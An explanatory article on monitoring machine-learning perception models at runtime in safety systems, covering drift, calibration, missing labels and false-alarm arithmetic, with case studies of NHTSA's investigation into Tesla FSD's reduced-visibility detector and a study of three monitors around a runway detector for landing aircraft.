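# Monitoring machine-learning models while they run in safety systems: performance, data quality and communication

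## What a running system can and cannot check about itself

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. To build one that finds pedestrians, engineers collect many street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks. Runtime monitoring means checking such a model while it is in use. Ordinary software needs monitoring too, but it tends to crash, stall or return an error code when it fails, whereas a model tends to return a wrong answer in the right form. For example, the computer may keep running and return a response in 40 milliseconds, but the response leaves out a pedestrian.

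A safety system either is meant to prevent harm, like a smoke alarm or a hospital's early-warning score, or can cause harm if it fails, like automatic steering. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) distinguish these systems from others by the consequences of a mistake. The owner of a smart camera can delete a blurred photograph, and hardly anyone notices an odd word in an automatic translation, but an error in a medical diagnosis or a self-driving car can lead to a failure that nobody can reverse or ignore.

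*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why testing before release is not enough. A model that learns from examples has no full specification, and its reasoning is hard to trace. The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system should work, contains far more possible images than anyone can test. Neural networks, the kind of model in most camera systems, can also be wrong with high confidence. Systems therefore use a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model's inputs, internal state, outputs or connections during use and can reject a result or raise an alarm. The monitor does not have the ground truth, the correct answer for the current input, because a system that had it would not need the model.

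### From sensor to brake

A car travelling at 50 km/h might have a forward camera that delivers ten images, or frames, a second. Ashmore and colleagues describe such systems as a loop of sensing, analysis, planning and execution. The camera captures a frame. The model analyses it and returns a box around part of the frame, the word "pedestrian" and a score of 0.97. The planner compares the distance to that box with the braking distance, about 14 metres on a dry road, and picks an action. The brakes execute it, which changes the scene in the next frame.

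The earliest check a running system can make is on its input. A monitor can compare a frame's brightness and noise with those of the training images, which engineers have done to detect water drops on a lens. It can also use an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress and rebuild images. Autoencoders tend to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor rejects any frame whose reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold. A separate team can build these checks without changing the model. But because the checks ignore the model, they have little information for detecting its failures on clear frames.

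An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one that the model gets wrong, whether or not it looks unusual. For example, a foggy frame may be OOD, but it is harmless if the model still finds the pedestrian. If the model misses a pedestrian in a sharp, sunny frame, that frame is OMS and dangerous. Much of the research on monitoring neural networks aims to detect OOD inputs. Ferreira and colleagues think it is better to detect OMS inputs. They cite a benchmark, which some of them worked on, in which most OOD detectors produced many false alarms and many misses when tested on whether they could detect the model's errors.

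A monitor can also look inside the model. One method records which artificial neurons in a chosen layer respond to the training images and flags a new frame if it produces a pattern unlike those recorded. This method uses what the model has learned, but researchers have not agreed on which layer to watch, and the best choice varies between datasets.

The output check that needs the least computation is a threshold on the model's score. Monte Carlo dropout needs more, because it runs the model several times with parts of it randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Another check measures how much several different models disagree. A monitor can also compare successive frames, because a pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears within half a second is probably a detection error. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that there is something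 solid where the model has detected an object, but it cannot confirm what a road sign means.

If a system sends frames or commands over a network to a remote computer or a human supervisor, the communication link needs its own check. The monitor can check the age of the last message and look for gaps in the message numbers. It can tell immediately whether a message has arrived, but finding out why one has not is harder, because a crashed computer and a broken connection look the same from the other end. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, add that distributed systems scatter their logs and that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every part at the same moment.

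An alarm is useful only if the system then responds sensibly. In complex systems that depend on vision, this response, called the fallback, is usually a handover to a human driver or an emergency stop. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a handover can be hazardous when there is no time to react, and that stopping dead on a motorway may also be unsafe. Gentler responses exist for particular faults. For example, a backup sensor can take over, or a system that cannot distinguish a car from a truck can classify the object as a "vehicle". Most studies of monitors do not cover the response.

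### One frame or many

A check on a single input has to finish before the planner acts. At ten frames a second, the model and its monitor share 100 milliseconds per frame, so a method that runs the model five times may be too slow for the car's computer.

A check on a stream instead tests whether the model or its surroundings have changed, and it needs many inputs to do so. Suppose a model's error rate doubles from 1 frame in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and suppose for the moment that someone can count the errors. In a batch of 1,000 frames, the expected count rises from one to two. That difference is too small to reveal the change, because an unchanged model will produce two or more errors about a quarter of the time if errors are independent. In 36,000 frames, an hour of driving, the expected count rises from 36 to 72. Random variation around 36 is typically about 6, so the doubling is easy to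 detect.

Stream checks can run continuously or on a schedule over accumulated data. Both are common in the 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources on how practitioners monitor deployed models that Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) review in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*.

### What can drift

The situations that a system meets have a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct answer. This distribution can be factored as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y). Drift is a change in the distribution over time, and each kind of drift is named after the factor that changes.

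In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. A detector trained on summer photographs meets its first January, when people wear hoods and long coats. The images look different, but a person in a coat is still a pedestrian. (Usage varies. Ferreira and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for changes such as fog, darkness or a faulty sensor, and call the winter coats a semantic shift.)

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a clinic might use a model to estimate from symptoms whether a patient has influenza. The share of patients who have it might rise from 1 in 50 in June to 1 in 5 in January, while the disease produces the same symptoms in both months.

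Concept drift is a change in p(y | x). Suppose a city reserves its red-painted lanes for buses starting on Monday. Photographs of a red lane taken on Sunday and Monday may be identical, but the correct answer to "may this car drive here?" has changed from yes to no.

The distinction between label shift and concept drift is less clear than their definitions suggest. Suppose a patient has a combination of fever and cough that is eight times as common among people with influenza as among people without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of influenza by eight, which gives a 14% chance of influenza in June and 67% in January, when the disease is more common. Label shift therefore also changes the correct probability for a given input, but anyone who knows the new frequency of the disease can calculate the change, whereas that frequency is not enough to correct for concept drift.

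Concept drift is also the hardest kind of drift for monitors to notice, because it can occur without any change in the inputs or the model's outputs. Naveed and colleagues found that changes in the distribution of inputs (feature drift) and of outputs (prediction drift) are among the properties that practitioners monitor most. Only 2 of their 94 sources describe monitoring concept drift. An unchanged distribution of inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model is still correct, and a change in that distribution does not establish that the model has got worse.

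### What a score of 80% means

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80% turn out true. For a yes-or-no question with score s(x), this means P(y = 1 | s(x) = p) = p for every value p that the score takes.

A model's calibration depends on the population it is used on. Suppose an influenza model is perfectly calibrated in January and gives a patient with fever and cough a 67% probability of influenza. If nobody adjusts it, it will still give 67% in June, when the correct probability is 14%. Even a perfectly calibrated model may not help in deciding whom to treat. If 20% of January patients have influenza, a model that gives every patient 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which patients are more likely to have it.

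Neural network scores are often poorly calibrated to begin with. A typical classifier computes a raw number z for each class and converts these numbers with the softmax function, which gives class i the score exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The scores are positive and sum to one, so they look like probabilities, but Ferreira and colleagues stress that softmax only normalises numbers and often yields overconfident predictions. They give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with no category for dogs. The scores for the existing categories must still sum to one, and the formula can give most of that total to a single wrong category.

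If a model's confidence scores remain calibrated on current data, their average gives an estimate of its accuracy without labels. The estimate depends on that calibration, because unlabelled data cannot determine a model's accuracy without some assumption about what has changed.

### When the correct answer arrives

A label is a recorded correct answer, and how soon it arrives depends on the task. When a model predicts where the car ahead will be in half a second, the radar provides the label half a second later, but the label for a prediction of death within 30 days may take 30 days to arrive.

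Other labels are available only for selected cases. If the clinic swabs only the patients whom its model flags, it can count false alarms but not misses, because it doesn't learn which of the other patients had influenza. Sometimes the response to an alarm makes the label impossible to obtain. If the car brakes and no collision follows, nobody can tell from the record whether it would have collided without braking. Most camera frames are never labeled at all.

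Rao and colleagues quote a source that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Their report is mainly about generative AI, but Ferreira and colleagues describe the same difficulty for cameras and robots and call it the oracle problem. They propose recording the frames and sensor readings, having them labelled afterwards, and repeating this periodically, which is laborious.

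When ground truth is missing, operators rely on proxy metrics, quantities they can measure during use that stand in for the error rate. Fifteen of the sources in the November 2026 review report missing ground truth as a problem, and eight offer some remedy, mostly proxies. It is still unclear whether these proxies track real errors. Naveed and colleagues recommend comparing them with later labels for a sample of cases, including some that raised no alarm. A sample of alarms alone cannot show what the monitor missed.

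### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor that accepts or rejects each result can catch an error, miss an error, reject a correct result or pass a correct result. Suppose the camera model errs on 1 frame in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct frames. An hour at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames, which divide as follows.

| | Model wrong (36 frames) | Model right (35,964 frames) |
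|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | error caught: about 34 | correct result rejected: about 719 |
| Monitor accepts | error missed: about 2 | correct result passed: about 35,245 |

The monitor has cut the errors that reach the planner from 36 to about 2, but it has also raised a false alarm every five seconds. Only about 1 alarm in 22 is real. If every alarm triggered the brakes, the car would be undriveable.

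Most alarms are false because errors are rare. With error rate e, catch rate r and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is re / (re + f(1 − e)). For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, roughly a twentyfold reduction. Researchers commonly measure how many bad inputs a detector catches when its threshold lets 95% of good inputs through. That threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate, far above the 0.095% needed here, and would mean about 1,800 false alarms an hour on this camera.

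Frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that confuses the monitor in one will probably confuse it in the next. Waiting for three alarms in a row would therefore prevent fewer false alarms than it would if frames were independent. In that case, the chance of three successive false alarms would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and the car would have one such run every three or four hours. The hourly averages in the table are correct even if frames are not independent, but they don't show how errors cluster. The 36 errors may be scattered frames, most of them harmless because the next frame corrects them, or a single stretch of 3.6 seconds in which low sun hides a pedestrian. The monitor may well catch or miss that entire stretch, so the 95% figure would not describe its performance there. Clustering also makes the earlier comparison of 36 errors with 72 less reliable,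 because the difference may be one patch of glare against two.

Waiting also lengthens the detection delay, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the alarm. Two extra frames add 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h, with a braking distance of 14 metres, travels almost 3 metres. For a stream check the delay may be hours or weeks, and a monthly comparison can leave a fault in place for a month before anyone looks.

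### How practitioners monitor now

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages, which are defining what to watch, observing it, detecting problems, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still choose most of the metrics, help set the thresholds and do much of the investigating. The most frequently reported difficulty, with 31 cases, is finding where in the system a fault began. Fifteen sources report badly set thresholds and poor alerts, which wear out the engineers who receive them. Most automated responses either block an unacceptable output or retrain the model, and retraining is too slow to help a car avoid a pedestrian in front of it.

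The review also sorts monitoring by the part of the system it covers: data preparation, the model, multi-step AI agents, the computing infrastructure, and the application that uses the result. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. This gap matters less for a braking system, which has no AI agents to monitor.

There is little evidence that any of this works. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 report an evaluation in live use. This is partly due to how the reviewers chose their sources. They excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployments, even those that had done well on benchmarks, and they included 39 tool websites, whose purpose is to attract users. The review also mostly covers models that run in data centres. Only one of its 94 sources deals with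 monitors on the device itself, where a car's camera model has to run.

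## Tesla's detection of blinded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone to find the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. Earlier cars also used radar. When Tesla began to drop the radar in mid-2021, it sent its cars a software update containing a "degradation detection system", an onboard monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and to warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is concerned that this system does not work. NHTSA's investigation file is public, except for much of what Tesla has told the agency.

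### Nine crashes

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four such reports in which a Tesla crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. On 17 October 2024 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

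On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and lists six more incidents to analyse. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* says the agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027 in this case.

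In the first phase, in 2024, NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In the second phase, in 2026, it described the suspected defect as a failure of the monitor, the degradation detection system, to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency's questions revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the driver was alerted too late to react or not at all.

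Nine crashes show that the monitor can fail but not how often, because when it warns in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash and so no report. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter of 24 questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asks for some of the missing figures: the distance driven in each mode every month since July 2024, and the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses the detector produced in Tesla's own evaluations.

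The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Under the July letter, a crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, so a crash still counts if there was a handover just before impact. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) had used a 30-second window.

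Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, about seven months after the crash on 28 November 2023. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. The agency gives these dates but does not state that the report prompted the update.

### Tesla's account

Much of Tesla's account is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, because they explain how FSD works in reduced visibility and would help competitors. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that has no public version. Outsiders therefore depend on Tesla's public statements and NHTSA's summaries.

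According to those summaries, Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that its updated detector "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. This is a modest estimate for a company to make of its own update, since "affected" does not necessarily mean prevented and the estimate leaves out the other six crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency's concern covers both the original detector and the updated one.

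Tesla made a stronger claim publicly on an earnings call in April 2025, when it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA mentions this claim in the summary that closed its preliminary evaluation. That summary shares its title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), with the document that opened the next phase. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for a technical description of the capability, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

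The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed image. If so, it could help, because ordinary image processing reduces a wide range of brightness to 256 levels, and two dark tones that the sensor recorded as different may come out the same. But once a pixel reaches its maximum, more light doesn't change its reading, and no later processing can recover the difference. The claim, as the agency reports it, also covers only glare, and not fog or dust, where particles scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

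### Checks on the picture

Tesla has not made public how its detector works. NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for their training data and classification thresholds, which suggests that both are trained models. Engineers can also calculate simpler measures directly from the pixels and combine them with statistical detectors of unusual images.

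Blur weakens edges. A common test for it compares each pixel's brightness I with that of its four neighbours:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4 I(x, y)

At a sharp edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 200, L is 150 on one side and −150 on the other. If blur spreads the jump over five equal steps, L is 30 and −30 at the two ends and zero in between. The test computes the variance of L over the picture, which depends on the square of L, so the blurred edge contributes 1/25 as much as the sharp one. If the variance is below a threshold, the picture counts as blurred. However, a sharp picture of an empty, snow-covered road has few edges and can fail the test, while raindrops on the lens can add edges to a blurred picture and help it pass.

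A pixel is saturated when it reaches its maximum value, 255 on the usual scale. The monitor counts saturated pixels and raises an alarm if their share of the picture is too large, but their position matters too. In a picture of 1280 by 960 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees, a car 100 metres ahead is about 26 pixels wide and 22 high, roughly one pixel in 2,000. Low sun could saturate that area and barely change the total, whereas a white lorry close by might saturate a tenth of the picture and do no harm. Dividing the picture into tiles and checking each one helps, especially if the tiles over the lane ahead have stricter limits. Glare can also make the picture paler without saturating any pixels, which the count would miss.

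A contrast check should catch that veil. The simplest version divides the standard deviation of the pixel values by their mean, and a low result indicates a washed-out picture. Fog is harder to detect because its effect depends on distance. An object's contrast with its background falls roughly as e^(−βd), where d is its distance and β measures the fog's density. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%, so a visibility of 200 metres gives a β of about 0.015 per metre. An object 20 metres away then keeps 74% of its contrast, but one at 150 metres keeps about 11%. The road just in front of the car may still look crisp, so the picture's average contrast can be acceptable even when the distant part, which matters most at high speed, has almost vanished. The check can also raise a false alarm on a grey road under a grey sky.

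To find a blocked lens, the monitor looks for parts of the picture that stay the same while the car moves, as a patch of mud would. This takes some time and does not work when the car is stationary. The monitor must also ignore areas that rarely change, such as clear sky or the car's own bonnet. A thin film of moisture is hard to detect because the moving scene remains visible through it. Electrek reports that condensation can form inside Tesla's camera housings and that the system sometimes fails to detect it.

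A frozen frame is an old picture that the camera or computer keeps delivering as if it were new. The monitor can check that timestamps and frame numbers advance. It can also check for frames with identical pixels, which are suspicious because electronic noise makes two real frames differ slightly even when nothing moves. If a faulty component gives an old picture a new frame number, only the pixel comparison will reveal it. Neither check detects fog or glare, because a foggy frame can still be new.

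### Comparison with a second sensor

A second kind of sensor, such as radar, can detect objects missing from the camera picture. Car radar uses wavelengths of a few millimetres, which pass through fog and dust far better than visible light, and sun glare does not blind it. The monitor projects each radar detection into the camera picture and looks for a matching object at about the same position and speed. If the radar keeps detecting something 80 metres ahead while the camera model reports an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong.

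When the camera and radar disagree, the monitor has to work out which one is wrong. Radar is worse than a camera at telling directions apart, and it also picks up overhead signs and metal plates in the road. If the car brakes for every radar detection that the camera doesn't match, it will brake for bridges. If the monitor ignores stationary radar detections to prevent this, it may also ignore a stopped car. Comparing the sensors also can't reveal an object that both miss. Suppose the camera model misses 1 object in 100 and the radar misses 1 in 50. If the misses were independent, both would miss 1 object in 5,000, but small objects that reflect little are hard for both to detect, so the real rate will be higher.

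A car with several cameras can compare their images to detect mud on one lens, but low sun ahead may dazzle all the forward cameras at once, and fog affects every camera.

Tesla has considered the role of radar internally, though the details are secret. One document it gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It has asked for the messages, test records and safety assessments behind the document. The title alone is weak evidence because it doesn't show which situations the document covers. Electrek reports that Tesla removed the radar against its own engineers' advice.

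### Why one camera is not enough

Without a second sensor, the monitor has to rely on the same camera images as the model it is checking. If a frame shows a road fading into bright haze after 60 metres, the road beyond may be empty or there may be a stopped car in the haze. If both scenes produce the same pixels, no software can tell them apart from that frame. Earlier frames help only if they showed the car before the haze hid it. In some of the crashes, FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, possibly because the camera never had a clear view of it.

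The monitor can estimate how far the camera can see, for example from the distance at which lane markings disappear. The planner can then limit the car's speed so that it can stop within that distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 14 metres to brake from 50 km/h needs about 68 metres from 110 km/h. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels about 15 metres before braking, for a total of about 83. With a clear view of only 60 metres, it would have to slow to about 92 km/h. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which this calculation requires. The estimate can also be wrong, because lane markings disappear at the top of a hill or where the paint has worn away.

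Good training examples are also hard to collect. A person labelling frames can mark one as hazy but cannot mark a car that the haze has hidden completely. Test cars with radar or lidar could supply labels for hidden cars, if they recorded enough fog, glare and dust. The agency has asked how many of Tesla's training, validation and test images show these conditions. If such images are rare in the data for both the monitor and the driving model, both may fail in the same conditions.

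A strict quality check would also reject usable frames, such as those with glare where FSD can still follow the car ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla which updates since April 2023 reduced false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether the detector missed more real cases as a result.

### The time budget

A correct alarm may still come too late. The July letter asks Tesla to state four time intervals for each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver. The table lists these intervals with invented times for a car that rounds a bend into low sun at 110 km/h.

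| Interval | Assumed time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction comes into view → system recognises it | 1.5 s | 46 m |
| Recognition → decision to stay engaged or disengage | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Recognition → alert to the driver | 1.0 s | 31 m |
| Alert → disengagement | 4.0 s | 122 m |

The decision and alert intervals overlap because both start at recognition. FSD disengages 6.5 seconds (1.5 + 1.0 + 4.0) after the glare comes into view, and by then the car has travelled about 199 metres.

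The driver may have much less time than that, because the real deadline is the obstacle. Let t₁ be the time to recognition, t₃ the time from recognition to alert, r the driver's reaction time, v the speed and b the braking distance. If the driver waits for the alert and then brakes to a stop, the distance needed is

D = v(t₁ + t₃ + r) + b

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, D is about 190 metres. If a stopped car is 150 metres ahead when the glare begins, the driver starts braking 28 metres from it and hits it at about 85 km/h. This happens even though the driver reacts promptly and all the assumed times are met.

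A driver who is watching the road and brakes as soon as the glare appears needs only about 114 metres and stops in time. The alert matters most to a driver who is looking elsewhere, who will probably react more slowly. With a reaction time of 3 seconds, D rises to about 236 metres.

An alert that comes one second before impact leaves the driver about 31 metres to stop. Even if the driver braked at full force instantly, the car would hit a stationary obstacle at about 80 km/h. Alerts as late as those the agency describes are therefore almost useless for avoiding a crash at this speed.

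The first interval grows if the monitor waits for several consecutive bad frames, for example to ignore sunlight flickering through a row of trees. At ten frames a second, waiting for ten frames takes one second, in which the car travels 31 metres. A fog bank on a straight road allows more time because it may be visible well before the car enters it. The car can also travel less far by slowing as soon as the monitor detects the problem, without waiting for the driver, and NHTSA asks whether FSD brakes or steers at or before disengagement.

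### The driver as fallback

An alert helps only if the driver notices it and is ready to act. According to the July letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. A quieter alert is less annoying when it is false, but a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a silent yellow message.

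Drivers may also not know what Tesla expects of them. NHTSA suspected in 2024 that drivers in the first four crashes may not have realised that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, which means judging whether conditions suit FSD. In a separate message filed with the investigation, NHTSA expressed concern that an FSD function could encourage drowsy drivers to use the system and rely on it too much. A footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision. But when someone wrote online that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". The July letter quotes this reply among 15 examples and asks Tesla whether each is accurate.

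The investigation was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the eight include the questions on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", false braking and the data for each crash. Tesla's answers on the four time intervals and on the change to the alert were still due on 12 August.

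## Runway detection for landing aircraft: three monitors in series

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three monitors placed in series around a detector that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. On 2,212 images with known answers, the monitors together caught 48% of the detector's errors but also rejected 39% of its correct results. Tesla has not published how often its camera monitor gives correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

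### The detector and its images

A vision-based landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the camera image. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway and crops the image to it. A second model finds the runway's corners in the crop, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position and attitude (roll, pitch and yaw). If the box cuts off part of the runway, the later stages may have too few corners to work with.

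Dario and colleagues studied only the detector. They used YOLOv5-n, a smaller version of a common object detector, which suits a small onboard computer because it processes an image in a single pass. Their images come from LARD, a public dataset of runway approaches. Its 12,212 training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio.

The operational design domain (ODD) has four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, it is fully visible, the weather is clear daylight, and the aircraft is inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) before the runway. It allows a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees of deviation to either side, and limits roll, pitch and yaw.

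Only 7,868 of the training images, or 64%, were inside the cone, although the dataset was made for landing research. The team discarded the rest, trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Splitting by runway matters because views of the same runway are nearly identical, and a random split would have put some of them in both sets. The 2,212 test images show another 79 runways.

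The test images are synthetic too, because the team left out LARD's real photographs. This is a common limitation. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents an enlarged version of the dataset, reports that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

The team counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, was at least 0.7. This threshold is strict enough that a box of the right size fails if it is a fifth of its width too far to the left, because it scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box anywhere. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

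### How the three monitors work

The ODD monitor runs before the detector. It takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, and rejects the image if any value is outside the cone. Two nautical miles from the runway, for example, the aircraft must be roughly 142 to 246 metres up and within 259 metres of the centreline. Engineers can inspect and certify a rule like this. The monitor can use the aircraft's position to check a system that calculates that position because the cone is so wide that a rough position is enough. The monitor does not check the weather, because LARD does not record it.

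The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor also runs before the detector. It reduces the image to four numbers: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy and the amount of edges. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are. A standard formula for it is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of pixels with brightness level k. The result is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 when all 256 levels are equally common.

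For each of the four numbers, the team fitted a beta distribution to the values in the training images. This distribution covers a fixed range, here 0 to 1, and its density is proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1). Depending on a and b, the curve can peak in the middle or lean to either side. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls in the extremes of the fitted distribution, for example the outermost 1%. Because it checks the numbers separately, it accepts an unusual combination of ordinary values.

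The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor runs after the detector and checks for signs that the answer is wrong. For each bounding box the detector draws, its last layer before the output produces a list of numbers called logits. The team collected these lists from the training images, grouped similar ones, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. These limits define a many-dimensional rectangular region around each group, and the monitor rejects a detection that is outside every region. For example, if the first number in a group ranges from 2 to 5 and the second from −1 to 1, a new detection with the values (3, 0) is inside that group's region and one with (3, 4) is outside it.

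The team built the boxes from correct detections only, following *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). A few errors with unusual logits can stretch a box until it accepts almost anything. When Guérin and colleagues excluded misclassified training images from the data used to build a monitor of this type, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were real stayed at about 68%.

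### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Let f(x) be the detector's answer for image x, y the correct answer, and m(x) the monitor's decision, with 1 for reject and 0 for accept. Over n test images, Dario and colleagues calculate:

- Safety gain: SG = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n
- Residual hazard: RH = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n
- Availability cost: AC = (number of images with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n

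Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. The table gives the results per 1,000 images. For comparison, its last column shows the number of errors one would expect to catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
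| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

The three monitors together reject 408 images, and the model is wrong on 97 of them. Rejecting 408 images at random would catch about 82 errors, 15 fewer. The model is wrong on 105 of the 592 images the monitors accept, or 17.7%, compared with 20.2% of all images.

Most of that advantage comes from the OMS monitor, which catches almost twice as many errors as random rejection. The ODD monitor catches only five more errors than random rejection and the OOD monitor only two more, differences that could easily be chance in a test of this size. The detector is right on 80% of the images inside the landing cone and 78% of those outside, so being outside the cone hardly affects its accuracy. With the OMS monitor alone, 18.1% of accepted results are wrong, only slightly more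 than with all three monitors, and the system rejects 66 correct results instead of 311.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain (97 errors caught) is close to the sum of their separate gains (127). Three independent monitors would catch about 102. The overlap is therefore small, but monitors that rejected images at random would overlap just as little.

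A simpler check might have done as well. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so an image in which the detector draws no box is always an error. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of the boxes it drew were correct. This works out to about 899 boxes per 1,000 images, which leaves at least 101 images without a box. A rule that rejects empty answers would catch all of those errors and reject no correct result. (The published figures do not quite agree, since missing 21.9% of the runways should make at least 219 images wrong, and not 202.)

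Input checks can also be weak on road scenes. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several monitors to predict a road-scene detector's misses from properties such as weather, time of day and brightness. Two of them, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, were no better than a random monitor, with safety gains of 0.193 and 0.185 against 0.202. Small differences between these figures mean little, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor when the detector and images are the same, and here they do not.

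### From images to landings

Counting images treats every error as equally dangerous and every rejection as equally costly. The three measures come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, who define them more generally. Let S be the total safety score of everything that follows an answer, and M the total progress of the mission. Averaged over all situations,

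SG = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

RH = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

AC = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

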